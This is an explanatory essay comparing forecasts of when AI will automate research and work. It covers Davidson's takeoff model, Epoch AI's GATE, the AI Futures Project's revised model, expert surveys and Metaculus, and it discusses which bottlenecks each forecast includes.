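### Adding AI's help with research

In 2023, Tom Davidson added a factor that Cotra's method left out, the help that AI gives its own developers. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, forecasts AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his model, more effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, including research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. The tasks left to people limit this speedup until automation is nearly complete. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted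 by economic value, to AI that can do them all, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

With Davidson's original settings, full automation arrived around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 rerun of the model, changed two of them:

- Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. (The Astral Codex Ten review gives the original figure as 3.6.) This change alone moves the date to late 2034.
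- AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This alone moves the date to 2032.

Together, the two changes give a forecast of late 2028. The second matters so much because Davidson assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a roughly millionfold increase in effective compute. If today's systems are already past 1%, less than that remains. But much of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which is a judgement based on a few tests and interviews.

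The rerun also offers three scenarios. The most aggressive assumes that computing and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, and puts full automation in 2026. The central one assumes a modest slowdown and gives 2027–28, while the most conservative gives 2035. The average is 2030. The aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed, because Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in its own research as late as August 2026. The central scenario has done better. In it, AI is capable of automating at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic's index stood at 26% in August, though it measures supervised work and Claude did the grading. The central scenario also has revenue at leading AI companies growing three- to tenfold in 2025. OpenAI's growth was near the bottom of that range, with annualised revenue rising from $6 billion to over $20 billion, according to Sherwood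 News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

The scenarios compare the price of a single training run with what companies can afford, but they leave out the rest of a company's computing budget, of which the final run is a small part. In a reply to a reader, the forecaster accepted that total costs would be much higher than the stated training costs. The scenarios therefore cannot show that the plan is affordable.

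### When delay has a price

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the rest of the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, AI automates more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. *GATE* takes the amount of computing needed for full automation from Cotra's report. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE*'s median settings imply that AI will be able to do every economically useful task in 2034. Epoch AI stresses that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

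GATE treats slow construction as an extra cost. If *x* is the computing power added per year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

Increasing computing capacity by 10% a year costs about a third more than normal, increasing it by 100% costs ten times the normal amount, and increasing it by 200% costs 39 times the normal amount. From a starting rate of 100% a year, a hundred times as much money would build computing only about four times as fast. The formula sets no maximum speed, so a buyer with enough money can always build faster. Its two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, but a new cutting-edge factory now takes four to five years, including permits.

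In the simulation, heavy investment overcomes the bottleneck. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, came to only $500 billion. Under its default settings, the model also projects 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

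Potlogea and Ho then added more obstacles by assuming that investors doubted full automation was possible, AI developers could not capture all the benefits of their research, and workers could not move to new tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive (more than 30% a year) around full automation. They conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

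That is a reasonable lesson from the model, but the 2034 date is weakly supported. If the model's investors spend far more than real ones, it probably leaves out something that holds real investors back. *GATE* lists omissions such as shortages of training data, laws that reserve some jobs for people, and competition between companies. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which could speed up growth.

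### If computing slows down

Whitfill and colleagues ask what happens to the time horizon if companies cannot keep increasing their computing at the past rate. They applied their model, in which the horizon's growth slows in proportion to that of computing, to OpenAI's own spending projections. Growth slows from about 2028 in those projections, and the model gives these delays:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
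|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra computing helps less and less | 7 years |

The last two rows differ only in how much a given increase in computing lengthens the tasks a model can do. There is too little data from the two model families studied to rule out either assumption.

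These delays also depend on the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling took four months instead, the leading models would reach a one-month horizon around May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. So a slowdown in 2028 might not delay this milestone, though it would still delay later ones.

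The model assumes that computing is the only limit on research, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and his co-authors also tried a version in which human researchers matter, where halving the growth of computing cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that staff would keep growing about 1.6-fold a year, so this version doesn't cover a company that suddenly gains thousands of AI researchers.

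### Why AI 2027's forecasters moved their date

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. That is an AI that can do the work of a company's whole coding staff if every coder were as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With median settings and superexponential growth in the time horizon, the model gave January 2027. A new version in December 2025 gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference:

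| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| Experiments need computing | about 1 year later |
| Computing and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| New estimates for other settings, mainly the growth of the time horizon | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this came from AI's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from bottlenecks that the old model had underestimated or left out. For example, it did not account for software improvements becoming harder to find, so in that model, AI that doubled research output would double the pace of progress forever. A programming mistake also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help.

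The project now uses a slightly different target, an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for this was 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Lifland had added more than a year to his model's result to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

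The assumed shape of the growth curve matters about as much as the bottlenecks. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gives 2029 if the time horizon grows superexponentially and 2034 if it grows exponentially. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gives 2030. The forecasters have since revised their dates, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which favours the earlier end of the 2029 to 2034 range.

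Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. The project defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. In the model's median case, better judgement about what to research would not sustain acceleration without more computing or better coding. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last.

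For comparison, the project also extrapolates revenue. In late 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's current output, around the end of 2031. This method includes no bottleneck, and the project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### What do surveys and forecasting sites expect?

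In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, or that the word "occupation" made them think of obstacles that "task" did not. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

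*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a stricter definition. An AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the institute's panel has to agree that such a system exists. The experts gave a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, their median year was 2050, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel might also not agree until some time after such a system exists.

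In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, neither of which amounts to superhuman intelligence. The weaker target is a single system that passes four tests, including a mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger target also requires the system to assemble a model car, which makes robotics a possible bottleneck.

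| Method | Trend it extends | Bottlenecks it includes | Latest date and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Effective compute | Limits on spending, slow progress in algorithms | About 2050 (2040 in Cotra's 2022 update): impact like the Industrial Revolution |
| Davidson's model, 2023 | Effective compute, with help from AI | Tasks left to people | About 2030 in the 2025 rerun: AI can do all cognitive tasks |
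| GATE, 2025 | Effective compute, paid for by economic growth | Cost of fast construction, tasks left to people | 2034, not an official forecast: AI can do all useful tasks |
| Time horizon with slower computing, 2025 | METR's time horizon | Slower growth in computing | 2033: half of one-month tasks |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | METR's time horizon, with help from AI | Experimental compute, harder ideas, slower growth in inputs | 2030 or mid-2032, since revised: AI replaces a company's coders |
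| Revenue, December 2025 | AI companies' sales | None | End of 2031: $100 trillion a year |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Respondents' judgement | Whatever they had in mind | 2047: every task; 2116: every occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel's judgement | Includes agreement that the target has arrived | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100: beats top professionals in non-physical work |
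| Metaculus, July 2026 | Forecasters' judgement | Includes robotics for the later date | August 2028: four tests; October 2032: broader tests |

The dates in the last column are for different milestones, so they can't be averaged. A company could replace all its coders years before AI beats top professionals in every office job. Some forecasts also use inputs from others, so they don't independently confirm a date around 2030. GATE takes its computing requirement from Cotra, and the rerun of Davidson's model takes its growth rates from Epoch AI.

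### Where people with the same data disagree

One disagreement is whether the trend already includes the delays. Chips were scarce and training runs took months throughout the years in which the time horizon doubled every seven months and then every four, so subtracting these delays from an extension of the trend would count them twice. But the trend also includes large yearly increases in chips, money and staff. If those increases shrink, past progress is a poor guide even if each delay stays the same length.

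Forecasters also expect different new bottlenecks. Kokotajlo suspects that part of the recent acceleration is temporary. Companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, when it used little of their training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses most of that compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute does. In December 2025 he therefore thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. The time horizon METR measured in March 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown, but its later measurements are too unreliable to show whether one has begun.

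The biggest disagreement is about whether automation removes bottlenecks. Whitfill and his colleagues assume that it can't, because chips limit the pace of progress. In Davidson's model, AI improves both chips and software, so the bottlenecks weaken as automation spreads. The AI Futures Project takes a middle position. Its model includes a shortage of experimental compute, but Lifland expects faster progress after full automation than the model predicts. He argues that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer chips. The 2026 calibrations don't settle the disagreement, because they put self-sustaining acceleration either out of reach for now or close to the borderline.

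### How have earlier forecasts fared?

The slower forecasts have mostly underestimated measurable progress. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow at most about a third as fast as Epoch AI later found. AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

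Some of the faster forecasts have been too early about what computing progress would lead to. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated trends in computing power to predict human-level machines in 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI 2027*'s forecasters pushed back their date within a year, mostly because they had made errors in modelling automation. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not yet passed, and neither have most of the others.

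Forecasts for the next few years may be harder to check. Kokotajlo worries that by 2027 METR will have almost stopped measuring time horizons because of the rising cost of longer tasks. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was still growing exponentially or had started growing faster than that. He would rather extrapolate from a careful study, repeated every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding, but nobody has that data.
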